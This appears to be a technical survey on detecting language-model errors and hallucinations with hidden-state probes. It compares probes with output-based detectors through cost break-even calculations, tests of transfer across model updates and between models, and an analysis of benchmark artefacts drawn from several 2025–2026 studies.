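Suppose an operator now checks each answer by sampling five more, and a probe would be equally accurate. All the prices that follow are assumptions. At 50 cents per million generated tokens, the 1,000 extra tokens cost 0.0005 dollars per answer. The probe costs 15,000 dollars more to set up than the sampling detector, including 5,000 labels at 1 dollar each and 100 hours of engineering at 100 dollars an hour. The operator recovers this after

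15,000 / 0.0005 = 30 million answers

The result depends heavily on which detector the probe replaces:

| Case | Gain per answer | Answers needed to recover 15,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Probe replaces five extra answers | $0.0005 | 30 million |
| Probe replaces one extra answer | $0.0001 | 150 million |
| Probe replaces perplexity, equally accurate | about 0 | never |
| Probe replaces perplexity, catches 50 more errors per 10,000 answers | $0.005 | 3 million |

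The last row assumes that both methods raise the same number of false alarms and that each extra error caught is worth 1 dollar after the cost of reviewing it. A probe can't save computation compared with perplexity, so its whole value comes from the extra errors it catches. If each were worth only 5 cents, the operator would need 60 million answers. If computation gets cheaper, the case for the probe weakens in the first two rows but hardly changes in the last, because catching an error is worth just as much.

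A probe can lose money if the model it was built for is replaced too soon. At 100,000 answers a day, reaching the break-even point of 30 million answers takes 300 days. If the operator replaces the model after 180 days, the probe will have saved 9,000 dollars in sampling, which is 6,000 less than it cost. Rebuilding it for the next model might cost less, say 5,000 dollars, because the engineers have done the integration once and can reuse the questions. With a new model every 180 days, the running total would be a loss of 6,000 dollars after the first model, a loss of 2,000 after the second and a gain of 2,000 after the third.

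### The cost of reviewing flags

Suppose a detector scores 10,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong, and flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 350 of the 500 wrong answers and misses 150. It also flags 950 of the 9,500 right answers, so only 27% of its 1,300 flags are correct.

If each flag takes a dollar's worth of a reviewer's time, reviewing all 1,300 costs 1,300 dollars, or 3.71 dollars per error caught. This may still be a good use of reviewers, since 1,300 answers picked at random would contain only about 65 errors. The cost per error is much higher when the model is more accurate. If 1% of the answers are wrong, the same detector produces 70 true flags and 990 false ones, and each error caught costs about 15 dollars. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only 80%, the cost in the first case rises to 4.64 dollars per error.

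Human review costs much more than computation. In the first case, it costs 13 cents per answer, 260 times the assumed price of five extra samples. For an operator with human reviewers, reducing false alarms therefore matters far more than reducing computation. Per 10,000 answers, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5% would save 475 dollars, whereas replacing five extra samples with a probe would save 5 dollars.

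Computation matters more if the system handles flags automatically. Sending the 1,300 flagged answers to a stronger model, at an assumed one cent each, would cost 13 dollars, which is comparable to the 5 dollars for sampling. The operator could also spend less on sampling by using a cheap detector to choose which answers to sample again.

Under the full formula, a detector recovers its fixed cost after far fewer answers when the alternative is no detector at all. If each caught error averts a loss of 10 dollars, the detector in the example averts 0.35 dollars of loss per answer and adds 0.13 dollars of review cost. It therefore recovers a fixed cost of 15,000 dollars after about 68,000 answers. The earlier example required 30 million answers because it compared a probe with an equally accurate detector that needs no training.

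### When the model changes

Some model updates don't require a new probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, updated the models in 12 ways and tested the old probes on the updated models' hidden states. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes requests and personal information, and distinguished unsafe prompts from similar safe ones, but none detected model errors.

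Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further for a particular purpose, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Across all updates, AUROC fell by this much in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information and in 8% for probes that detect unsafe prompts.

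Most of the damaged probes could be repaired. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the relevant information within the hidden states without erasing it. Realigning the hidden states, which requires no labels, worked in all 111 cases that needed a repair.

Error detectors may be harder to repair after a model update than detectors of harmful prompts. Duan's old labels stayed valid because a harmful prompt is still harmful after an update. But a fine-tuned model gets different questions wrong, so a probe that has learned which subjects the old model was weak in could fail even if the realignment is perfect. An operator would need newly labelled answers to check whether the probe still works.

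### Carrying a probe to another model

Replacing a model with an unrelated one is a bigger change, because separately trained models encode information differently in their hidden states. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) found that ordinary probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than guessing, even though the two models have the same number of layers and hidden-state size.

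Their own method, from October 2026, uses angles between hidden states. They pick 300 examples from the training data, called anchors, and run them through both models. For each new example x, they join the hidden states from all layers into one long list g(x) and compute its angle to the list for each anchor a:

angle = arccos( g(x)·g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖) )

The 300 angles are the input to a logistic regression. If g(x) were (1, 0) and g(a) were (1, 1), the angle would be 45 degrees, and it would stay the same if both vectors were rotated together or multiplied by positive numbers. A second model that arranges the same examples in the same pattern, but in rotated coordinates, therefore gives the same angles. A probe trained on one model's angles can then score the other model's without retraining.

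In the test closest to error detection, the probe predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution to a competition mathematics problem whether the final answer would be correct. The table gives the average AUROC over four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary probe on one layer, trained on the same model | 0.779 |
| Angle probe, trained on the same model | 0.818 |
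| Angle probe from another model, average | 0.752 |
| Angle probe from another model, best source chosen in advance | 0.780 |

For the last row, Bakker and Louizos chose the source probe that worked best on the other source models, so they needed no labels from the new model. They measure how much of the AUROC above 0.5 remains, which is (0.780 − 0.5) / (0.818 − 0.5), or 88%. For detecting unsafe replies, the figure was 85%. The baselines are other probes, so the mathematics result doesn't show how much of the transferable signal is problem difficulty, which a classifier might predict from the text.

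On multiple-choice questions, the probes kept 91%, but this is weaker evidence about detecting errors because the probe had to predict which option was right, not whether the model would choose wrongly. The models chose correctly on 96% of the two-option science questions, so a probe that identified the model's own choice would score well without ever detecting an error.

TruthfulQA is a more informative test because the models answered only 69% of its two-option questions correctly. Transferring the probes lowered the AUROC there from 0.891 to 0.731. On Llama 3.2 3B, the least accurate model on this dataset, all the transferred probes performed close to chance, although a probe trained on that model worked well. We would expect this if the transferred probes mostly detected the model's choice.

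Transfer can also fail on real error detection. On mathematics, the probe carried over to GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of 0.524, whereas one trained on that model reached about 0.785. An operator can't recognise such a failure without labelled answers from the new model. In the mathematics experiment, Bakker and Louizos used 2,000 labelled solutions for training, 500 for choosing settings and 500 for testing. Reusing a probe saves at most the 2,500 labels used for training and choosing settings, which would cost $2,500 at the price assumed earlier. The operator still has to pay for the test labels and most of the engineering.

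The threshold also needs checking, because transferred probes detect fewer cases at a fixed false-alarm rate than one would expect from their AUROC. At a 10% false-alarm rate on the two-option TruthfulQA questions, they identified only 34% of the cases in which the second option was right.

The method still requires access to the new model's hidden states, at every layer instead of one, and running the anchors through that model. For Llama 3.1 8B, each example becomes a list of 131,072 numbers, so 1,000 examples take up about 500 megabytes. Comparing one list with 300 anchors takes about 79 million operations, roughly 50 times as many as the one-layer probe uses but a forty-thousandth of the number needed to generate the answer.

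Bakker and Louizos also suggest developing probes on a small model and using them on a large one. A probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model itself. But this was another test of predicting the right option, where the labels are the same for every model. The same labels could have been used to train a probe on the larger model, so reusing the small model's probe would have saved only the computation needed to run the training questions through the larger one.

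## What hidden states add to output-based detection

A probe that is accurate on its own may add little to an output-based detector, because the two can catch the same errors. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and an output-based detector catches 80 of them. One probe catches 75 errors, but the detector misses only two of those. Another probe catches only 40, but the detector misses 12 of them. If both probes raise the same number of false alarms, the second is the more useful addition to the detector, even though it catches fewer errors on its own.

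Heavy overlap is likely, because the model computes its hidden states from words that anyone can read. The conditional gain measures what is left after the overlap:

Δ = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S)

Here S is the output information, H is the hidden states, and S + H is a detector that uses both. The gain from adding H depends as much on S as on H, so a reported gain is hard to interpret without knowing what output information the baseline used.

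### A baseline with five kinds of output information

In their October 2026 study of invented catalogue numbers, Li and colleagues tried to make S hard to beat. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on recalling these numbers (identifier recall) and on four-option cybersecurity questions.

The researchers combined the output information by stacking. First, a separate logistic regression for each of the five kinds of information gives every answer a score. A second-stage logistic regression then learns how much weight to give each score. It trains only on scores for answers that the first-stage classifiers did not train on, because a classifier that had memorised its training answers would otherwise get too much weight. To add the hidden states, the researchers gave the second stage a sixth score, from a probe, and changed nothing else.

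The table gives the AUROCs for Qwen.

| Information used | Identifier recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| The answer itself (catalogue number or letter) | 0.9826 | 0.4884 |
| Length, format and similar features | 0.6662 | 0.5329 |
| Full response, or text of the chosen option | 0.9286 | 0.5304 |
| Token probabilities and repeated answers | 0.8023 | 0.8256 |
| Prompt | 0.6456 | 0.5783 |
| All five | 0.9889 | 0.8198 |
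| Hidden states alone | 0.9438 | 0.8292 |
| All five and hidden states | 0.9905 | 0.8487 |

On identifier recall, the catalogue number alone is almost enough to predict whether an answer is correct, probably because the same numbers recur in the training and test answers, so a classifier can memorise which ones are fake. An operator could do better still by looking up each number in the catalogue, as Li and colleagues did to label the answers, so nobody would need a probe for this task. It is still useful for studying overlap.

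On multiple choice, token probabilities and repeated answers alone did slightly better than all five kinds of output-based signal combined. Hidden states add 0.023 over those two, compared with 0.029 over all five.

### Small gains near the ceiling

All four main gains are positive, but their sizes differ widely. In the last column, we divide each gain by the gap between the baseline AUROC and a perfect score of 1.

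| Model and task | Outputs | Outputs and hidden states | Gain (95% interval) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifier recall | 0.9889 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) | 14% |
| Llama, identifier recall | 0.9712 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) | 24% |
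| Llama, multiple choice, full response in baseline | 0.7689 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 (0.0264 to 0.0515) | 17% |

Qwen's baseline on recall is within 0.0111 of a perfect score, so hidden states could add little there. They achieve nearly as large a share of the possible gain on recall as on multiple choice, which suggests that the gains differ mostly because the baselines do.

A harder version of the recall task supports this explanation. Li and colleagues divided the catalogue numbers into five sets, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.0285, almost the same as on multiple choice. The comparison is only approximate, because the new split also changed which errors counted.

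Improving the probe increased the gain over the outputs only slightly on the original recall task. When the researchers turned each catalogue number into a statement that the number exists and trained the probe on those statements, the AUROC of the hidden states alone rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the outputs rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043. The type of probe mattered more on multiple choice. Logistic regression added 0.0289, but a small neural network added only 0.0045, with an interval that included zero, so a badly fitted probe can make useful hidden states appear to add nothing.

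Li and colleagues did not measure costs or choose thresholds, but we can roughly convert their gains into errors caught. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator accepts a 10% false-alarm rate, adding hidden states raises the share of Qwen's multiple-choice errors caught from about 50% to 57%. Since 18% of its answers were wrong, that is about 120 more errors caught per 10,000 answers. On identifier recall, where 8% were wrong, the gain is about four per 10,000. If each extra error caught is worth one dollar, as in the earlier cost example, a 15,000-dollar probe pays for itself after about 1.3 million multiple-choice answers or about 40 million recall answers.

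### Large gains over weak baselines

The gain from hidden states on Llama's multiple-choice answers fell by a third when the baseline used the model's full response instead of only the text of the option it chose. Qwen usually answered with a single letter, but Llama typically wrote an explanation of almost 900 characters. Including the full response raised the baseline's score by 0.022 and that of the detector with hidden states by only 0.001, so much of what the hidden states had seemed to add was already in the explanation.

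When the token probabilities and repeated answers were removed, the AUROC of Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell from 0.820 to 0.568, and the gain from hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257. But the final detector got worse, falling from 0.849 to 0.825. A researcher can therefore make hidden states look about nine times as valuable by leaving out signals that the operator may already have. Llama showed the same pattern, as its gain rose to 0.222 and its final AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.782.

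This result also provides the best economic argument for the probe. On Qwen's multiple-choice questions, the hidden states alone reached 0.829, about the same as the 0.826 from combining token probabilities with repeated answers, a method that required five extra answers per question. An operator without the budget for those extra answers could use the probe instead. However, Li and colleagues did not test the token probabilities separately. Reading the model's probabilities for the four letters takes almost no extra compute, and these probabilities may account for most of the 0.826.

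Both models are small by current standards, and both tasks concern cybersecurity. The baseline represents text only by the frequency of words and short character sequences, and it doesn't use semantic entropy or a second model as judge. A stronger baseline using the same text might reduce the gains further.

### Another model's hidden states as the control

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used much stronger text-based detectors. They trained one probe on the hidden states of a target model and others on the hidden states of different models given the same question. Each probe predicted whether the target would answer correctly. The other models compute their hidden states from the question alone, so their probes need no access to the target and count as output-based detectors.

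The target models, whose errors were to be predicted, were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, tested on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. On the full test sets, the target's own hidden states had little or no advantage over those of other models. On factual questions, Gemma was the only target whose own hidden states were clearly the best predictor of its errors. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best at predicting the other models' errors, so Gemma may simply represent questions better, without having special information about itself. On mathematics, even an embedding model, which converts text into numbers and never answers questions, predicted errors as well as the target's own hidden states did.

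But agreement between the models could hide an advantage. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. If a probe on Llama's hidden states perfectly predicted Llama's own results, it would also correctly predict Qwen's results on roughly 800 of 1,000 factual questions, without any information specific to Qwen.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore repeated the test using questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. They reused the probes trained on all questions instead of training new ones on this subset. On these questions, the target model is right exactly when the other model is wrong, so a new probe could have predicted whether the other model was right and reversed that prediction.

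On these questions, the target's own probe beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. When the researchers added the larger Qwen-3-32B as another outside reader, the leads were between 0.015 and 0.034, and seven of the nine remained statistically significant. On mathematics, the target's probe had no consistent lead.

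A plausible reason for the difference is that factual accuracy depends on what a particular model memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem itself. The results by layer fit this explanation. On factual questions, the lead was near zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, but it did not grow this way on mathematics.

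The test shows that models carry some information about their own factual recall that other models lack, but it exaggerates how useful that information is. In the disagreement subset, an outside probe is handicapped because anything it has learned about the other model's success points to the wrong conclusion. The target's own probe also does poorly there. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the reported lead and percentage imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for its own probe and 0.50 for the best outside one. An operator has to score every question, and on the full factual sets, with Qwen-3-32B among the outside readers, the difference between the target's own probe and the outside probes ranged from −0.012 to +0.021.

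Much of the usable signal also comes from the subject of the question. When Ashuach and colleagues gave the target only the names and nouns from each factual question, the probes kept 54% to 75% of the margin by which their AUROC exceeded 0.5. On GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probes fell to chance.

All these probes used hidden states from the question, before the model had answered. Hidden states at the answer usually predict errors better, and they might contain more information that another model lacks. The study also compared probes on the target model's hidden states with probes on another model's, but did not combine them, so it does not show how much adding the target's hidden states to the other model's would improve error prediction.

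### Models that predict each other's mistakes

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, compared larger models and used fine-tuning instead of probes. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict, from text, whether each model's answers to exam questions from the MMLU benchmark were right. A model with special access to its own knowledge should predict its own mistakes better than the other model can.

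When the predictors were given the answers, Qwen judged both models better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the subject matter. Qwen answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 78.3% for Llama. Without the answers, the two predicted each model's results about equally well.

The second comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Llama's predictions were correct 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, but Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting that Llama would be right would have scored about the same. Two predictors that barely improve on this guess will have similar scores even if one of them has special information.

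Xiao and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-8B, to predict errors using roughly 10,000 labelled answers from each of eight models. On average, its AUROC was 0.041 higher than that of separate predictors trained on one model each. It predicted Qwen3-8B's own errors with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. For Llama3-70B, it reached 0.849, compared with 0.584 when Llama3-70B judged its own answers without being trained to do so.

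The shared predictor also worked on models it had not trained on. It scored 0.877 on Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.876 for a predictor trained on that model. On the small model Phi-3-mini, it scored 0.876, compared with 0.853 for the dedicated predictor. It needs only the question, the response and the name of the model that wrote the response, so an operator could use it on a closed commercial model. The main experiments did not include a probe on the target model's hidden states at the answer, which might have done better.

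### Finding where a hallucination starts

An outside model may also be able to locate errors within an answer. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers on hidden states to find the first token of each hallucinated passage. These tokens are rare, so the study measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve.

For answers by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this area was 0.362 with SmolLM2's own hidden states and 0.471 with those of Gemma 2 2B. But Gemma is the more capable model, and the higher score may only reflect its greater knowledge. To test this, Gupta and Buscaldi used SmolLM2 to monitor the larger Mistral-7B. The best classifier scored 0.242 with SmolLM2's hidden states and 0.221 with Mistral's own, compared with 0.005 for guessing.

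That lead is too small to establish that the outside model was better. The test contained only 57 tokens that began a hallucination, the researchers trained each classifier once, and two of the five classifiers did better with Mistral's own states. In another experiment, switching from selected layers to random ones raised one classifier's score for SmolLM2 from 0.330 to 0.380, a larger difference than the one between Mistral and its observer. The result still casts doubt on the assumption that a model's own activations must be the best place to look for its errors, because a model with a quarter of the parameters did about as well.

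### Separating errors from difficult questions

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests whether a probe detects anything beyond the difficulty of the question. The model has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for each token. The probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on synthetic logic problems. The main test covered only responses that had not yet stated an answer.

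On the first set of problems, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.515 and hidden states 0.758, an apparent gain of 0.243. On a second set of 1,164 harder problems, the gain over token probabilities was 0.153. Adding six facts about each problem to the baseline, such as the number of rules and the length of the proof, raised the baseline from 0.530 to 0.681 and cut the gain to 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). The drop doesn't show how much of the probe's signal is difficulty, and the method of combining hidden states with the baseline also changed between the 0.153 and 0.053 figures. An operator would not know one of the six facts, the correct option, so the gain over a realistic baseline might be somewhat larger.

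Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem controls for difficulty. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and the six facts. But a simple classifier using the words of the same 48 tokens reached 75%. In most pairs, the wrong answer came sooner than the right one, and the probe was close to chance in the others. The probe may mainly have detected that the model was about to answer too early, which was apparently also visible in the model's wording.

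Once the model had finished four answers to each problem, adding the probe did not measurably improve a baseline that used the answers' agreement, length and token probabilities. The probe's remaining advantage was that its score was available after 48 tokens, when an operator could still stop a bad answer and save the computation needed to finish it. These results come from one small model and artificial problems, and the same test on school mathematics was inconclusive.

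### Lower cost or new information

If another model can predict errors equally well from the text, access to the target's activations reduces the computation needed for detection but adds no new information. By the earlier estimates, an 8-billion-parameter model reading the text needs about 2.5 million times as many operations per answer as a linear probe on hidden states that the target has already computed.

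In money, the saving per answer is small. At the earlier assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens, the reader would process a 50-token question and a 200-token answer for 0.000125 dollars, and probably for less, since reading text is cheaper than generating it. Both detectors need labelled answers, so the main extra cost of the probe is the work of exporting hidden states from the serving software. If that takes 100 hours at 100 dollars an hour, the operator recovers it after

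10,000 / 0.000125 = 80 million answers

Including the cost of setting up the second model would lower this figure. Replacing the target would raise it, because a new target needs a new probe, or at least a repaired one, while the reader's hidden states stay the same. The operator would still have to check the reader on the new target's answers, but Xiao and colleagues' results on Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B suggest that the reader might not need retraining.

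The calculation changes if the target's hidden states reveal errors that the reader misses. This is most likely on factual questions, where Ashuach and colleagues found information specific to the target. If each extra error caught is worth $1, a probe that caught one more error per 10,000 answers would add $0.0001 of value per answer, nearly as much as the entire saving in computation.

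## Benchmark artefacts and loss of accuracy on new data

The value of a probe in the preceding calculations depends on its accuracy on a test set. The probe may be less accurate in use, either because the test set contains clues to the right label that real answers lack, or because the real answers differ from those the probe was trained on.

### Answers the model did not write

Many datasets supply one right and one wrong answer to each question. Researchers feed these answers to the model and record its hidden states, a practice called teacher forcing. Researchers then don't have to label the answers themselves, because the dataset already shows which one is wrong. But the right and wrong answers often come from different sources and differ in style.

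Suppose a dataset takes its right answers from an encyclopedia and has a chatbot invent the wrong ones. Three right answers have 1, 2 and 2 words (e.g. "Canberra"), and three wrong ones have 8, 9 and 11 (e.g. "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest city"). Every wrong answer is longer than every right one, so using length to detect errors gives an AUROC of 1. In use, one model writes all the answers. If its right answers have 7, 9 and 12 words and its wrong ones have 8, 9 and 11, the wrong answer is longer in four of the nine possible pairs and the same length in one, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. A probe that has learned to recognise length from hidden states would fail in the same way.

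Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, looked for such clues in six datasets. In four of them (HaluEval, TruthfulQA, a medical set and a legal set), the prompt contains the ready-made answers. As a control, they measured how similar each answer's wording was to the reference answer, without using a language model. This similarity score had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal set, 0.71 on the medical set and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The control can't be used as a detector because it needs the right answer, but it shows how well wording alone predicts a dataset's labels.

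DRIFT is a detector that uses logistic regression on the differences between hidden states at four layers. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when it was rerun on HaluEval with answers that the model had written itself.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report inflation of up to 0.43, but the rerun shows a drop of only 0.34. The 0.43 figure matches the gain from combining four detectors on the medical dataset (from 0.548 to 0.979), which is not a comparison of the same detector with and without the clues.

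Output-based detectors can also exploit clues in the wording of ready-made answers. A classifier trained on token probabilities scored 0.87 on HaluEval without using hidden states. *HalluSAE* had its largest lead on HaluEval, and if its detector was trained on the ready-made answers, some of its 0.929 score may come from their wording.

### What remains after the correction

Hussain and Kantarcioglu base their conclusions mainly on RAGTruth and HaluBench, which they describe as sets of freely written answers that people or a judging model labelled afterwards. They tested 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B, and the table gives the AUROC for some of them.

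| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording control | 0.98 | 0.69 | n/a | 0.77 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Classifier on token probabilities | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

On HaluBench, the two probes did much better than the output-based detectors, averaging 0.88 over twelve models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. The paper's conclusion gives their lead over SelfCheckGPT as more than 0.12, but its tables show a lead of nearly 0.38 on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.32 on average. However, HaluBench may contain clues in its wording. The wording control scores 0.77 on it in the results table, but about 0.5 in a diagram in the same paper. If 0.77 is right, the probes beat the control by only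 about 0.14.

Most of the other detectors did little better than guessing once the clues were gone, but the results varied more than the paper claims. It reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, although its table also includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. The 0.78 came from a probe trained on how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. This probe scored 0.82 on HaluBench. If the RAGTruth result holds up, hidden states can be used to detect errors in that dataset, but the method requires ten generations per question.

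*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) also found hidden states nearly useless for locating hallucinated tokens. Its best linear probe on a single layer had an AUROC of 0.527, even though the researchers used the test data to choose the layer. Features computed outside the model reached 0.770 to 0.833, and adding hidden states lowered this to 0.748 to 0.793. A well-fitted classifier can ignore useless inputs, so the drop suggests the combined classifier overfitted its 16,384 hidden-state inputs. The study therefore probably understates what hidden states could add.

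### Probes that hardly need the source

Many systems retrieve documents and have the model answer from them. To find statements the documents don't support, a detector should need to compare the answer with the documents. *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* (Magata and Shimomura, 2026) tested whether probes do this. Magata and Shimomura trained separate probes on the model's hidden states when it was given the answer alone, the answer with the question, or the answer with both the question and the documents.

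On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, the probe given the question, the documents and the answer had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.97. The probe given only the answer achieved 80.6% of that improvement over guessing. If half of the answers were wrong, for example, guessing would score 0.5 and the answer-only probe about 0.88 (0.5 + 0.806 × 0.47).

Two controls tested for simpler mistakes in the experiment. One shuffled the labels, which should reduce performance to chance if the experiment is sound. The other replaced the answers with hashes, codes that keep none of the wording. The results indicate that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers, not from a leak elsewhere in the procedure.

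A probe that detects errors from the answer alone may be using information the model learned in training rather than an artefact. That information may be enough to identify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false without any document. But if a company's revenue isn't in the training data, the source is needed to tell whether it was 4.2 or 4.8 million dollars. A probe that separates right and wrong answers of this kind without the source is probably detecting how people or chatbots write wrong answers.

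The answer-only probe's performance depended heavily on how the wrong answers were written. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them from the question, the documents and the right answer, the answer-only probe did nearly as well as the full probe. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote short answers, it was much weaker, and adding the question helped modestly but consistently. Magata and Shimomura did not report results for a plain text classifier on the same answers, so it is unclear whether an operator could get the answer-only signal without hidden states.

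### Detectors that fail outside their training data

A benchmark can still contain shortcuts after the ready-made answers are removed. RAGTruth has three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from JSON data. For Llama 2 7B, human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues therefore tested a rule that flags every business description and nothing else (*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, EMNLP Findings, 2025). The rule had an AUROC of 0.712, while four published detectors scored between 0.704 and 0.746.

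A linear probe on the hidden states could tell without error whether a prompt contained JSON, so a detector trained on all three tasks can easily learn the same rule. ReDeEP, which uses the model's attention to the source and had the best published scores, reached 0.73 on the whole dataset but only 0.64, 0.58 and 0.40 within the three tasks. An ordinary logistic regression scored between 0.64 and 0.69 within each task, so hidden states did carry some information about errors in RAGTruth, contrary to what *PARALLAX* suggests. The results may differ because Dubanowska and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B answers it had written itself, whereas RAGTruth's original answers come from six older models, none of them Llama-3.3-70B.

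Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of short questions about Wikipedia passages. With Llama 2 7B, all five detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55, while a logistic regression trained on SQuAD itself reached 0.69. The JSON shortcut can't fully explain these low scores, because a logistic regression trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering task scored 0.51. Detectors trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth scored between 0.45 and 0.50.

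The definition of an error also differed between the datasets. In RAGTruth, people marked unsupported passages, while in SQuAD a judging model compared short answers with a reference. There is little reason to expect that a probe trained to find one unsupported detail in a long description will recognise a wrong name in a short answer.

Some of the AUROCs near 0.5 may also come from a bad threshold. Many of the reported AUROCs equal the average of the detector's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers, which suggests that the researchers computed them from yes-or-no verdicts instead of the detector's scores. For example, an SAE classifier trained on SQuAD flagged every RAGTruth answer, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. If its scores only rose on the new data, they could still rank the answers well, and a new threshold would fix the problem. But Azaria and Mitchell's probe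 reached only 0.55 on SQuAD in a test that does appear to measure ranking, so bad thresholds probably don't explain all of the low AUROCs.

### A probe that transfers between factual questions

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed* (ICLR 2026), got a much better result with an even simpler probe. It uses the hidden state h at the end of the question, before the model answers. They averaged the hidden states for questions that the model later answered correctly (μ_true) and incorrectly (μ_false), and computed

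w = μ_true − μ_false

score = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint of the two averages. A low score predicts an error. They trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on five other datasets without retraining. For comparison, they used the model's stated confidence and a text classifier, a logistic regression on an embedding of the question that they also trained on TriviaQA. The table gives the average AUROC over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

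| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training dataset) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The probe, trained on TriviaQA, transferred well to most short factual questions. It did little better than guessing on GSM8K, and more TriviaQA training data did not help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently. But the probe also transferred to questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so arithmetic itself can't be the cause. GSM8K problems require several steps, and a model can get every fact right and still make a mistake in one of them.

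The probe's lead did not extend to simple arithmetic, where the stated confidence of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.913 and the probe scored 0.835. The study also did not test any detector based on token probabilities or repeated answers, so it does not show that the probe beats strong output-based detectors on new data.

### Why the results differ

The two studies are compatible if a probe transfers only when the cause of the errors stays the same. All the factual datasets required the model to recall a fact and write a short answer, which the researchers checked against a known one. A probe that measures how familiar a question is to the model could therefore work on cities as well as trivia. The cause of the errors changes from trivia to GSM8K, and from unsupported details to wrong short answers, and in both cases the detectors' performance fell to near chance.

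The variety of the training data also matters. Probes trained on the narrower factual datasets sometimes transferred well, but less reliably than the one trained on TriviaQA. Their directions w were mostly at right angles to each other, which suggests that some had learned clues specific to one dataset. As with the pooled tests in earlier sections, part of any signal that transfers may just reflect question difficulty.

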